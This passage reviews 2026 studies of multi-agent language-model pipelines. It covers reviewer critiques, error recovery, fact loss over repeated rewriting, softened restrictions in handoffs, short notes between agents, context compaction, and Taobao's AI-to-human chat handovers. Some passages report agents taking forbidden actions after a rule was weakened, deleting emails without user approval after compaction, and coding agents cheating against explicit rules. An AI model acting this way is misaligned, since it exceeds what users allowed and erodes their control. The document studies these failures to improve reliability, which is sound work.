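A first model that ignores critiques is protected from a bad reviewer but gains little from a good one. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs, both built from copies of gpt-oss-120b, on 4,181 mathematics problems. One had a planner, a solver and a separate reviewer. In the other, three models discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

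The separate reviewer was right in 86% of its warnings, compared with 64% for warnings in the group discussion. But its useful critiques changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% in the group, and led to a repair 5.1% of the time, compared with 28.6%. The group solved 89.2% of the problems, and the pipeline with the separate reviewer solved 85.2%. The designs differed in several ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to ignored critiques.

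Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered accuracy. Putting the critique into the text the solver was working from helped somewhat but didn't close the gap with the group. A single model that kept retrying solved 78.8% of the problems with about an eighth of the tokens the pipeline used.

### Recovering from an earlier fault

A reviewer needs something to check an answer against. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that a later stage can recover from an earlier fault to the extent that the lost or wrong item is re-derivable, meaning that the stage can work it out again from the original problem.

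The four stages of their pipeline extracted the facts from an arithmetic problem, set up the calculation, computed the result and formatted the answer. Each later stage normally saw only the previous stage's output. The researchers put a false step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output, then varied whether the later stages could also see the original problem. Each model attempted 120 problems.

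| Model | Pipeline without the fault | Fault, later stages can't see the problem | Fault, later stages can see the problem | One direct call, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 51.7% |

Showing the problem to the next stage produced most of the gain. This alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3%, and added only about 60 tokens to the 920 it already used per problem. Replacing the words of the problem with blanks removed the benefit, so the extra length wasn't what helped. The more words the researchers left visible, the more the models' accuracy recovered.

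For the two Qwen models, adding a reviewer that couldn't see the problem to the faulty pipeline changed no answers. Letting the reviewer see the problem raised accuracy by 61 points for the larger model and 58 for the smaller. In pipelines without a fault, adding a reviewer that couldn't see the problem lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama.

When the later stages already received the problem, adding the outputs of all earlier stages, which included the fault, made no detectable difference for three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points. A single direct call may be a simpler fix, since it beat the fault-free pipeline for three of the four models in the table.

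These were arithmetic problems, and their text contained everything needed to solve them again. In the double-charge case, a receiver with the payment log could correct an assistant that wrongly reported no earlier refund. But it couldn't use the log to correct a wrong date for the bank's deadline, because only the customer's message contained that date. Such an error can remain in every later restatement.

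## Facts and rules restated from model to model

Restatement can lose correct facts as well as preserve wrong ones. If each of six models in a chain kept a random 98% of the facts it received, about 89% would remain at the end.

Psychologists have used chains of this kind since 1932, when Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story from one to the next, as in the game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) replaced the people with language models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. For 50 steps, each model in a chain rephrased the previous model's text, continued it, or took inspiration from it. The researchers then checked how well a text's starting tone, difficulty or length predicted its final one. If the starting value hardly matters, texts are converging as they move through the chain. This convergence was stronger for more open-ended tasks, and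 stronger for toxic language than for length. The study did not measure how many facts survived, and a message can keep its tone and length even if a fact in it, such as a deadline, has become wrong.

### Twelve facts, six rewritings

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measured how many facts survived repeated rewriting. A program put twelve invented facts into a template to produce a short brief about a software migration, an incident or a shipment. The facts included who owns a task, how many days remain, what has to happen first and what nobody may do. A model rewrote the brief in an assigned format and passed it to a fresh copy of itself, which saw only that message and had to reissue the complete handoff. This happened six times. After each rewriting, a separate grader model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.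 Recall is the share of the twelve questions that the grader answered correctly.

Zeng tested five formats. The bank's deadline in the double-charge case might look like this in each:

- Free prose: "She needs to sort this out with her bank by Friday."
- Prose with a precision instruction, which tells the model to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly: "The bank will accept a dispute until Friday."
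- JSON, a nested data format, here with six fixed headings such as people, quantities and constraints: the deadline goes under "constraints".
- Triples of subject, relation and object: "bank, accepts dispute until, Friday".
- Key-value lines, for which the model invents the labels: "dispute_deadline: Friday".

With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, the choice of format hardly affected recall, which was at least 97.3% in every format after six rewritings. Key-value lines scored lowest, losing 2.7 points at the first step and almost nothing afterwards. Prose written under the precision instruction gave perfect recall with 143 tokens per message, while JSON gave 99.8% with 194. JSON also made the model do about four times as much hidden reasoning, so the prose cost about 63% less in billed output.

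Real agents do other work as they pass messages on, so Zeng also had the strong model identify the most urgent item at each step, and explain why, before reissuing the handoff. Its messages grew by 24–53%, but recall changed by no more than 1.8 points in any format.

### Why JSON starts badly and ends well

The weak model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card. Four of the formats gave these results.

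| Format | Recall after the first rewriting | Points lost over the next five | Recall after the sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with a precision instruction | 96.2% | 14.5 | 81.7% |
| JSON | 80.0% | 4.7 | 75.3% |
| Key-value lines | 76.5% | 14.2 | 62.3% |
| Triples | 81.9% | 20.7 | 61.2% |

Free prose lost 21.8 points after the first rewriting, more than any other format. By the end, the best format had lost about two of the brief's twelve facts and the worst had lost almost five.

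To turn prose into JSON, the small model had to decide which heading each fact belonged under, and it dropped or garbled a fifth of the facts in doing so. After that, each later step only required reproducing a form with the same headings. Of the facts that were right in JSON after the first step, 94% were still right after the sixth, compared with 74–85% in the other formats. This moved JSON from fourth place to second.

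Key-value lines lost about as much as JSON at the first step but three times as much after that, so structure alone isn't enough to protect facts. Zeng suggests that JSON's fixed headings give each fact a stable place, whereas the key-value labels could change. This explanation is reasonable, but JSON was the only format with fixed headings, and small models are also trained on a great deal of JSON, so familiarity with the format could also explain the difference.

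JSON did not overtake the precision instruction within six steps. If each method kept losing facts at the same rate as before, JSON would move ahead at about the ninth or tenth step, which is further than most pipelines go. An instruction to copy names and numbers exactly therefore looks like the better default, even for a weak model. Zeng proposes that a strong model could write the first JSON message and weak ones could relay it. This would avoid the loss of facts when a weak model writes that message, though nobody has tested it.

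### A planted wrong name

Zeng used the weak model to test whether a structured message repairs errors, as the small loss in JSON might suggest. After the third rewriting, Zeng replaced one name with a plausible wrong one, for example changing the task's owner from Felix Okafor to Hassan Petrov. Zeng then continued the chain separately from the altered message and the unaltered one.

After three rewritings, the wrong name remained in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, while the true name remained in 86–100% of the unaltered chains. A format therefore preserves mistakes as well as it preserves facts, and key-value lines lost the wrong name most often only because they lost more of everything. The error did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts, although for free prose Zeng's data can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points.

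No model could have corrected this error, because nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was. If the brief had also contained an email address for Felix Okafor, a later model might have detected the conflict. An error in a fact that other facts depend on could do more harm than a wrong name.

This single-author preprint used synthetic briefs and tested only one model of each kind, so it can't show where between 1.5 billion parameters and a commercial model the losses stop. The strong model was also the grader, but a simpler check of whether the original wording survived gave similar results. Every fact was in the brief from the start, so the sender never had to pass on anything it had worked out for itself.

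### The fall from 90.7% to 22.5%

Zeng contrasts this near-perfect copying with a result from Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. That result appeared in the first version of *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (March 2026). The current version has different experiments and doesn't include it.

The first version also extends the data-processing inequality from one message to a whole chain. It proves that if no stage adds new information, a decision-maker with all the evidence does at least as well as any chain of delegated stages, because the decision-maker could write the same messages and take the same final action. This again assumes ideal use of the evidence, so one real model may still do worse than a team.

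To measure how much the chain gives up, the paper compares what an ideal reader would believe with the evidence $E$ and with only the final message $M$. If $Y$ is the right action and errors are scored by logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the gap is

$$I(Y;E) - I(Y;M) = I(Y;E \mid M),$$

which is the information about the right action that is in the evidence but not in the message. In the 60/40 shop, the summary that never mentions an earlier refund leaves a gap of 0.97 bits. A summary that mentions it in half of the relevant cases leaves 0.65. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors in the stated probability, the same two gaps are 0.24 and 0.15.

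The gap also adds up along a chain. Writing $M_0$ for the evidence and $M_1, \dots, M_n$ for the successive messages,

$$I(Y;E) - I(Y;M_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, I(Y;M_{i-1}) - I(Y;M_i) \,\right],$$

so in principle a designer can say which handoff lost what. In the March experiment, accuracy was 90.7% without delegation, 41.2% with two stages, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five. Nearly three quarters of the fall had happened by the time there were two stages, and the third did no visible harm. That isn't the steady decay one would expect from careless copying.

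The set-up explains much of it. The first stage was told to analyse the question without copying or answering it, and the later stages never received the question. If the analysis left out a detail, or even what was being asked, no later stage could recover it. Messages that gave probabilities did better than prose.

To reconcile the two experiments, Zeng proposes that strong models copy faithfully when told to, and that facts disappear when a stage has to turn them into something else or when the model is weak. This fits both experiments and the test in which the strong model had to pick out the most urgent item, because there it reissued the full handoff alongside its analysis. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, and one scored surviving facts while the other scored right answers. Zeng never ran a chain whose stages transformed the brief, so the explanation is plausible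 but untested.

### Limits of the reports and mistakes by the reader

The current version of *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* keeps the idea of an ideal reader but lets the last agent go back to the sources. It divides an agent's error rate into two parts,

$$V(H) + e(H).$$

Here $H$ is everything the agent has received, $V(H)$ is the lowest error rate anyone could achieve with it, and $e(H)$ is the extra error from using it badly. A receiver with the useless summary in the 60/40 shop can't get below a 40% error rate. If it guesses randomly in proportion to the 60/40 frequencies, it is wrong 48% of the time, so $e(H)$ is 8 percentage points. More thought can remove only those 8 points.

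A small experiment with invented service records compared reviewing reports with reviewing the original records. A language agent had to assign appointments using short reports from specialists, each of whom had read one record. It got five of eight cases right, as did a fresh reviewer with the same reports. A second reviewer, which could open the original records, got all eight right and opened an average of 2.25 records per case. The researchers calculated that the first two agents had already made the best possible use of the reports, so more review of the reports alone could not have helped. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

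Two reports of the same length can also leave the reader with very different amounts of work. Suppose a service centre has 100 appointments and capacity for 99. Each appointment has a 10% chance of having an outside provider who could take it, and that provider is equally likely to be any of 100 candidates. The specialist for each appointment may send a single yes or no.

If every specialist reports whether one particular provider is available, the coordinator can name someone at once in 9.5% of cases. But to finish every case correctly, it must open 9.1 records on average, by the paper's formula, and sometimes all 100. If the specialists report whether any provider is available, the coordinator can almost never finish at once, but it never needs to open more than one record. Someone who counted only immediate answers would therefore choose the first system, even though it is worse.

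### What a pipeline loses between its stages

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests more closely whether transformation causes the losses, without planting errors. A pipeline of three or four stages solves a mathematics problem. The first stage writes down what the problem contains, and the later ones set up and carry out the calculation. In one condition, each stage sees only the previous stage's output. In the other, each stage also sees the original problem. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions.

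Gemma 3 12B had the largest loss, 40.5 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, it solved 55.5% when the pipeline's stages saw both the problem and each other's messages, and 15.0% when they saw only the messages. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%, so the pipeline was not worth using even when its stages saw the problem. The newer Gemma 4 12B lost 37.0 points and gpt-oss-20B lost 22.5. In the main four-stage design, 17 of the 20 models showed a clear loss on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers.

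The instruction to the first stage made a large difference. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues told the first stage to pass on "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", with or without the relationships between the quantities, and to write either prose or a list. Gemma 3 12B then lost the following numbers of points.

| What the first stage had to keep | In prose | As a list |
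|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

A list of quantities can fail by omitting how they are related. Suppose Ana has 12 apples, 3 more than Ben, and the problem is to find how many they have together. The list might read "Ana: 12; difference: 3; find the total". A later stage then has to guess who has more, and it will get either 21 or 27. Prose makes the relationship harder to leave out, because a sentence about the 3 apples almost has to include it.

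Asking for the relationships reduced the loss caused by using a list on all nine models tested on MATH-500, but on only three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Across the main tests, scores fell by an average of 15.2 points when messages kept only the quantities and 3.9 points when they were meant to preserve the problem. This is stronger support for Zeng's explanation than the comparison with the March experiment, because the model and the problems stay the same and only the instruction changes.

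### Why the original problem helps and extra text doesn't

The gain came from the problem's content, which the message had left out, rather than from the longer prompt. Replacing the problem's words with blanks removed the benefit, as it had in the pipeline with a planted fault. Bu and colleagues gave three models the GSM-Hard problems with at most one word of each left visible. This dummy text added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, but accuracy fell by between half a point and one point.

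Accuracy barely improved when half the words in a problem were visible, and with three quarters visible it recovered only 15–40% of the loss. That seems natural for mathematics, where one missing condition can make a problem unsolvable.

If only one stage can see the problem again, it should be the stage that receives the incomplete message. In a pipeline where the loss occurred at a known handoff, showing the problem only to the receiver raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 23.5 points, compared with 25.0 points when every stage saw it. Showing it only to the sender lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The sender saw the whole problem but was still instructed to write down only the quantities. Showing the problem to the receiver worked better than showing it to the sender for all seven models on both sets of problems.

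Predicting where the loss will occur is harder. Bu and colleagues set a prediction rule in advance, based on what each stage passes on and whether the next stage may reason for itself, but the rule failed on held-out pipelines. A designer has to test the stages one at a time, giving each the original problem and checking whether accuracy improves.

The paper is under review, and its main results cover only two sets of mathematics problems and open models with at most 24 billion parameters. The losses were smaller on the only other kind of task that the researchers could measure cleanly. Mathematics is probably close to the worst case, since a customer-service message with one fact missing is often still good enough.

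### When a restriction becomes a remark

Zeng's grader checked whether a prohibition was still in the message, but a prohibition can remain in wording too weak to stop anyone. In the double-charge case, the first assistant might write "do not issue a second refund until we have traced the first". Two messages later, this could read "a first refund may still be on its way; worth checking at some point". The message still mentions the first refund but no longer forbids a second, so an agent in a hurry would send the money.

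In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often rewriting does this. In one of their invented office tasks, an agent has to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the company's security team hasn't approved it. A reviewing model reads the full case and identifies the missing approval. A second model writes the handoff, and a third, which can't see the policy, relies on the handoff to choose an action. The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six models, and the reviewer had correctly identified the restriction in every run.

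The researchers varied how the second model rewrote the case. They counted a restriction as weakened if the handoff left it out, dropped the details needed to act on it, or turned it into a caveat or a later task.

| What the rewriting did | Restriction dropped or softened | Forbidden action followed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the restriction on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened the case but kept its fields | 27.8% | 0% |
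| Brought in a similar case or past exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted the restriction into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the missing approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened the case over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated shortening damaged the most restrictions, but leaving the approval to someone else led to about twice as many forbidden actions. One possible reason, which Sun and colleagues didn't test, is that a recipient who reads "the next team will confirm approval" may assume somebody is dealing with it, whereas a gap in the message may prompt a question.

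These percentages don't measure how often models soften rules unprompted, because the experimenters asked for most of these kinds of rewriting. A separate comparison is closer to ordinary use. A light summary weakened 25.0% of restrictions and led to no forbidden actions, while what the paper calls a normal handoff weakened all 48 and led to the forbidden action 54.2% of the time. The experimenters also told the third model to treat the handoff as authoritative and to proceed despite mere caveats. A more suspicious agent, or one that could look up the policy, would presumably have taken the forbidden action less often.

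### Putting the restriction back

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. They described each restriction by stating that the action must stop, what is missing, who can provide it, and what to do in the meantime. Without repair, the third model recognised the restriction in 6.2% of runs and chose the forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four details added, it recognised the restriction in 99.2% of runs and never chose the forbidden action.

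The four parts weren't equally important. In another set of runs, the model chose the forbidden action 81.2% of the time without repair. Adding only the missing requirement, such as the security team's approval, reduced this to 73.4%. Adding only the statement that the action must stop reduced it to zero. A summary can therefore accurately report that "approval is missing" and still omit the instruction to stop, which is what mattered for the next step. For the shop, the handoff should include "no second refund until the first is traced" as an order, in its original words.

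The researchers also prevented most of the harm without changing the handoff, by telling the third model to check for visible authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. If the third model passes the same message on, the next model needs its own check. An evaluator who looked only at the final actions would have concluded that the handoffs were fine.

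## Chains of agents that inherit a short note

Zeng's briefs contained every fact from the start, so the models in those chains only had to copy them. An agent with a difficult case also has to discover facts, and it may pass the case on before it has finished. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu measured how much of what agents discover reaches their successors.

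### A world with hidden rules

Liu built 56 small text games, or worlds, whose rules the player has to work out. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps can be off, dim, bright or blinking, which indicates how to set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation. The second completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the player has made one further move first. The round ends if three moves pass without a correct completion, and four completions win the game. At the start, the player knows none of this, not even the goal. It sees lamps change and rounds end, and has to work out which of its actions caused these events.

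A round scores from 0 to 5 marks, and the fifth mark is the goal. Each round starts from a different situation, so a winning sequence of moves almost never works in the next round, and only a general rule is worth passing on.

For every world, Liu also wrote a note stating the rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 95.8% of rounds with this note and 0.6% without it. So a very short note can hold the rules, and a low score mostly reflects missing knowledge rather than poor play.

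### One player against eight

In the main comparison, a single agent plays eight rounds in one conversation and keeps its full history. In the chain, eight agents play one round each. Each agent after the first receives only a 300-character note, then uses that note and its own round to write the next one. Both arrangements use the same starting situations in the same order. The chain and single-agent scores below are averages over rounds 5 to 8, by which point there has been time to learn.

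| Model | No information | Chain | Single agent | Share of learning lost | Single agent's rounds to match the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | 3.0 |

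The share lost is the chain's shortfall divided by what the single agent gained from its history. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that is 0.64 out of 2.45 marks, or 26%. All six models lost something, and none of the six losses is likely to be due to chance. The last column compares the chain's eighth round with the single agent's progress. In the best case, the eighth agent in a chain did as well as a single agent after about four rounds. The chains learned slowly but were still improving in the eighth round.

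People did better in the experiment that Liu's design follows. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues had chains of eight people play unfamiliar video games and leave messages for one another. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. But this doesn't show that people write better notes, because each person had two attempts before writing and many of Liu's worlds take more than one round to understand.

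### Where the loss arises

An agent in the chain differs from the single agent in three ways. It is a new agent, it has only 300 characters about the past, and the writer of those characters had seen only an earlier note and one round. Liu ran two more chains to separate the effects of these differences.

In the first, the writer of each note could also read the complete record of screens and actions from every earlier round, but the next player still received only 300 characters. In the second, nobody wrote notes, and each new player received the complete record.

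Let $R$ be the score of the ordinary chain, $C$ the score when the writer can read the record, $F$ the score when the player receives the record, and $M$ the score of the single agent. The total loss is then

$$M-R = \underbrace{(C-R)}_{\text{summarising repeatedly}} + \underbrace{(F-C)}_{\text{summarising once}} + \underbrace{(M-F)}_{\text{changing the agent}} .$$

On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, the four scores were 1.65, 3.47, 4.29 and 4.24, which gives

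$$2.59 = 1.82 + 0.82 - 0.05 .$$

Liu did the same for two other models, each on its own ten worst worlds.

| Model | Summarising repeatedly | Summarising once | Changing the agent | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 2.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 2.03 |

A new agent with the full record did about as well as the agent that had played all the rounds. With GPT-6 Astra, the new agent did slightly better. One guess is that the single agent still had its own early theories in its context, while the record left out the players' reasoning. The result applies only when the receiver and sender have the same ability. In takeovers of coding work, some stronger models did worse with a weaker model's full record.

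Liu reports that letting the writer read the record recovers 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are probably too high as a general estimate, because Liu chose the ten worlds for their large losses. Some of those losses will have been partly bad luck, so rerunning the ordinary chain would probably have raised the scores too. The result for GPT-6.1 Sol on all 56 worlds avoids this problem. Access to the record raised that score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%. The confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 0.15 to 0.64 marks, but it excludes zero.

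### Longer notes and stricter instructions

Liu also varied the length of the note and the instructions to the writer. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on the same ten worlds.

| How the agent wrote the note | 300 characters | 600 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the previous note and one round | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| The same, revising the inherited note | 1.98 | | | |
| The same, as a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 1.57 | 1.95 | | |
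| The same, marking what it had verified and what it couldn't explain | | | 3.49 | |
| With the full record | 3.47 | | 3.47 | |

More elaborate instructions did little and the ledger made results slightly worse, but longer notes helped a great deal. At 1,500 characters, an ordinary note did at least as well as one from a writer with the record, so the loss of 1.82 marks from repeated summarising is specific to very short notes. Handoff messages are rarely that short. A designer who can't keep the record should at least allow a longer note, since going from 300 to 1,500 characters adds roughly 300 tokens, which costs almost nothing.

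### Why the rules go missing

Liu's explanation is that agents write their conclusions in the note. When a rule takes several rounds to work out, agents for most of the chain have only scattered observations that none of them understands yet. Each agent leaves its observations out of the note because it doesn't know they matter, so no later agent can combine them with its own.

In a simplified version of the world with the dials, suppose the second agent sets a dial to 3 while a lamp is dim, fails, and writes "don't set the dial to 3". The fifth agent sets the dial to 3 while the lamp is bright, and succeeds. Together, the two rounds suggest that the lamp shows the right setting. But the second agent had no reason to mention the lamp, so the fifth agent sees only a note that contradicts its own experience.

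If this explanation is right, the loss should be small on worlds that a single agent can work out quickly, and it was. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on worlds that the single agent first solved within two rounds, 0.62 on those it solved in the third or fourth, and 1.01 on those it solved later or never. Greater ability didn't remove the loss, because the stronger models lost most on worlds that the weaker ones could hardly learn.

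Liu also checked the notes against a list of each world's rules. If one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes had a rule right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. If a rule was missing, the next note included it only 14% of the time. At those rates, gains and losses balance when a note contains about 56% of the rules ($0.14/(0.14+0.11)$), but the actual notes levelled off at 50%. On twelve worlds, including the ten worst, late notes contained 24% of the rules in the ordinary chain and 47% when the writer could read the record.

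One result fits the explanation less well. Telling the writer to record what it couldn't explain should have preserved the observations later agents needed, but it didn't raise the score. Perhaps a round contains too many unexplained details for a writer to know which to keep.

### A similar result with stored lessons

Liu's worlds are small and synthetic, the paper has a single author, and the models come from only two providers. The code isn't public, so other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment. A separate study, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gives some reassurance. It compared several ways of keeping material from earlier grid puzzles to help GPT-5.4 solve new ones.

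| What the model kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The earlier examples themselves | 76.6% |
| Lessons, each written without sight of older lessons | 70.0% |
| Lessons written with older lessons in view | 50.0% |
| The same, with older lessons also open to rewriting | 43.2% |

Writing each lesson once lowered the score by 6.6 points. Letting the writer see and rewrite its earlier lessons lowered it by another 26.8 points, or 80% of the total loss. The split between the last two steps is less certain, because a version that could delete old lessons but not edit them scored 64.0%.

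Liu's writers still saw the previous note when they had the full record. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier summaries can mislead the writer of the next one, so hiding the old note might recover more of the loss, though Liu didn't test this.

### What this suggests about deferral

A model that defers because it is uncertain has usually not understood the case, so its summary may leave out the detail that would have explained it. This is an inference from Liu's results, since the experiment had no deferral rule. Every agent passed its world on after one round, whether or not the agent understood it, and the receiver was never a stronger model.

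In the double-charge case, suppose the payment log shows that the first refund went to a card ending in 4471. The assistant sees nothing odd in that and writes "refund sent, customer hasn't received it". A colleague may know that the customer's bank has just replaced that card, which would explain the missing money, but can make the connection only if the message includes the card number.

In a single deferral, the sender summarises once, from its whole record. The closest figure for that is the 0.82 marks in GPT-6.1 Sol's decomposition. Repeated summarising becomes a risk when a case goes from an assistant to a stronger model and then to a person, and each sender works from the last summary. Writing every summary from the record avoids this but takes more reading. Over eight rounds in Liu's game, the writers have to read 36 rounds' worth of records instead of 8. A support case with two handoffs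 would add much less reading.

### Running summaries in long conversations

A case can also be summarised several times before its first handoff. When a conversation approaches the limit of what a model can read, many systems replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The next compaction summarises that summary together with whatever has happened since. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

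*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what such summaries drop. In one test, coding agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: they couldn't copy the original, use the internet, or base their version on the original. The rules appeared only in the first message. Although the instructions for writing a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, on average the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65.

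Part of that rise may come from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, and the models didn't compact equally often. If the longest series of summaries came mostly from the models that dropped more rules, the average would rise even if no single model got worse. The cheating in these runs started before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain when it began.

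Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, also found growing losses in a simulated conversation with 20 project constraints. One round of compaction preserved 91% of the constraints, two rounds preserved 62% and three preserved 46%. If each round had preserved 91% of what remained, 75% would have been left after three. However, total compression also rose from 9 to 31 times, so the conversation was summarized more tightly as well as more often. Zahn and Chana also promote their own storage system as the remedy.

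A single compaction dropped a smaller share of the instructions in real conversations than the first compaction did in the test with three rules. Salle and colleagues took 269 instructions from 44 coding sessions with real users, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it was told to build from the files it has written, but an instruction such as "no second refund until we have traced the first" may exist only in the conversation.

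This also helps explain why compaction can look harmless. For the two models that could read about a million tokens, task scores barely changed whether the system compacted early or late. A test that scores only the finished program may not detect a forgotten restriction.

Summaries can also add unsupported content. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked the entries in one system's summaries against their sources. Up to 68% of the open to-dos had no basis in either the results of the agent's actions or the previous summary. In one case, a user asked the agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary listed the task as sending the whole list, and the agent did so. Of 35 failed runs, 29 went wrong when the agent carried out a specific entry in a summary. Similarly, in Liu's chains, false claims made up 18% of the text in late notes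 on GPT-6.1 Sol's worst worlds. The receiver of a deferred case would have trouble telling such unsupported claims from facts unless the message labelled them.

### Keeping the record within reach

Saving the record isn't enough to prevent these losses. In one test, Salle and colleagues wrote the full context to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did no better than ordinary summaries, and on a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Liu's writers could see the record as they wrote, but these agents had to decide to open the file. Their summaries also still came from the shortened conversation. The tasks left most of the agents' work on disk, so the file had less to add.

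Restrictions are easier to protect. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced this to 13.

In a larger set of tests, ordinary summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, compared with 81% in real coding sessions, perhaps partly because the researchers had inserted most of the instructions into long, unrelated material. They then had a small model read each user message separately and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which the system attached to the summary. The list kept over 90% of the instructions. Like Liu's better notes, it came directly from the original messages, and the system only added to it.

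## Taobao's handovers from an AI agent to human workers

A person who takes over a customer's chat can read what the AI agent wrote, look up the order and ask the customer for missing information. Few of the models in the earlier experiments could do all three. A large experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, suggests that these abilities aren't always enough.

The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024, and *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reported its results in May 2026. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent on some chats and handle the rest themselves. The other 345 workers handled every chat. The data cover 680,676 chats, including a baseline from the two weeks before the agent started work.

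### How a chat reached a worker

A simple chatbot handled each inquiry first. If it couldn't help, the system classified the chat as eligible or ineligible for the AI agent. Eligible chats made up 5.8% of the total and involved standard problems, more than half of them about payments. The agent identified the problem from the order and the chat history, asked follow-up questions, and followed the same written procedures as the human workers.

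Two programs monitored the agent's chats. One checked for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could do, and the other for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service. An alarm from either program passed the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in without one. Either way, the worker then finished the chat. Unlike a confidence threshold, the frustration alarm could go off only after the customer had reacted to the agent's answers.

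Alibaba paid the workers, who were remote gig workers, by the chat. For ineligible chats, it multiplied this pay by a bonus that depended on service quality. It paid for each eligible chat whether or not the AI agent had done the work, and the paper mentions no quality bonus for these chats. If there was none, a worker lost no pay when a frustrated customer gave an eligible chat the lowest rating.

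### What the worker could see

Supervisors could follow the agent's chats in a dedicated interface, so they had the conversation when they took over. In early 2024, a Taobao worker's screen also had a panel with the customer's contact details, order history and earlier contacts, and a searchable library of replies and procedures, according to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Workers who still had these tools in August received the fullest kind of handoff message, the record with access to the original sources.

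The paper on the AI agent doesn't mention a summary or a note explaining why the agent had failed. Workers probably had to work out the reason by reading, while handling about three chats at once.

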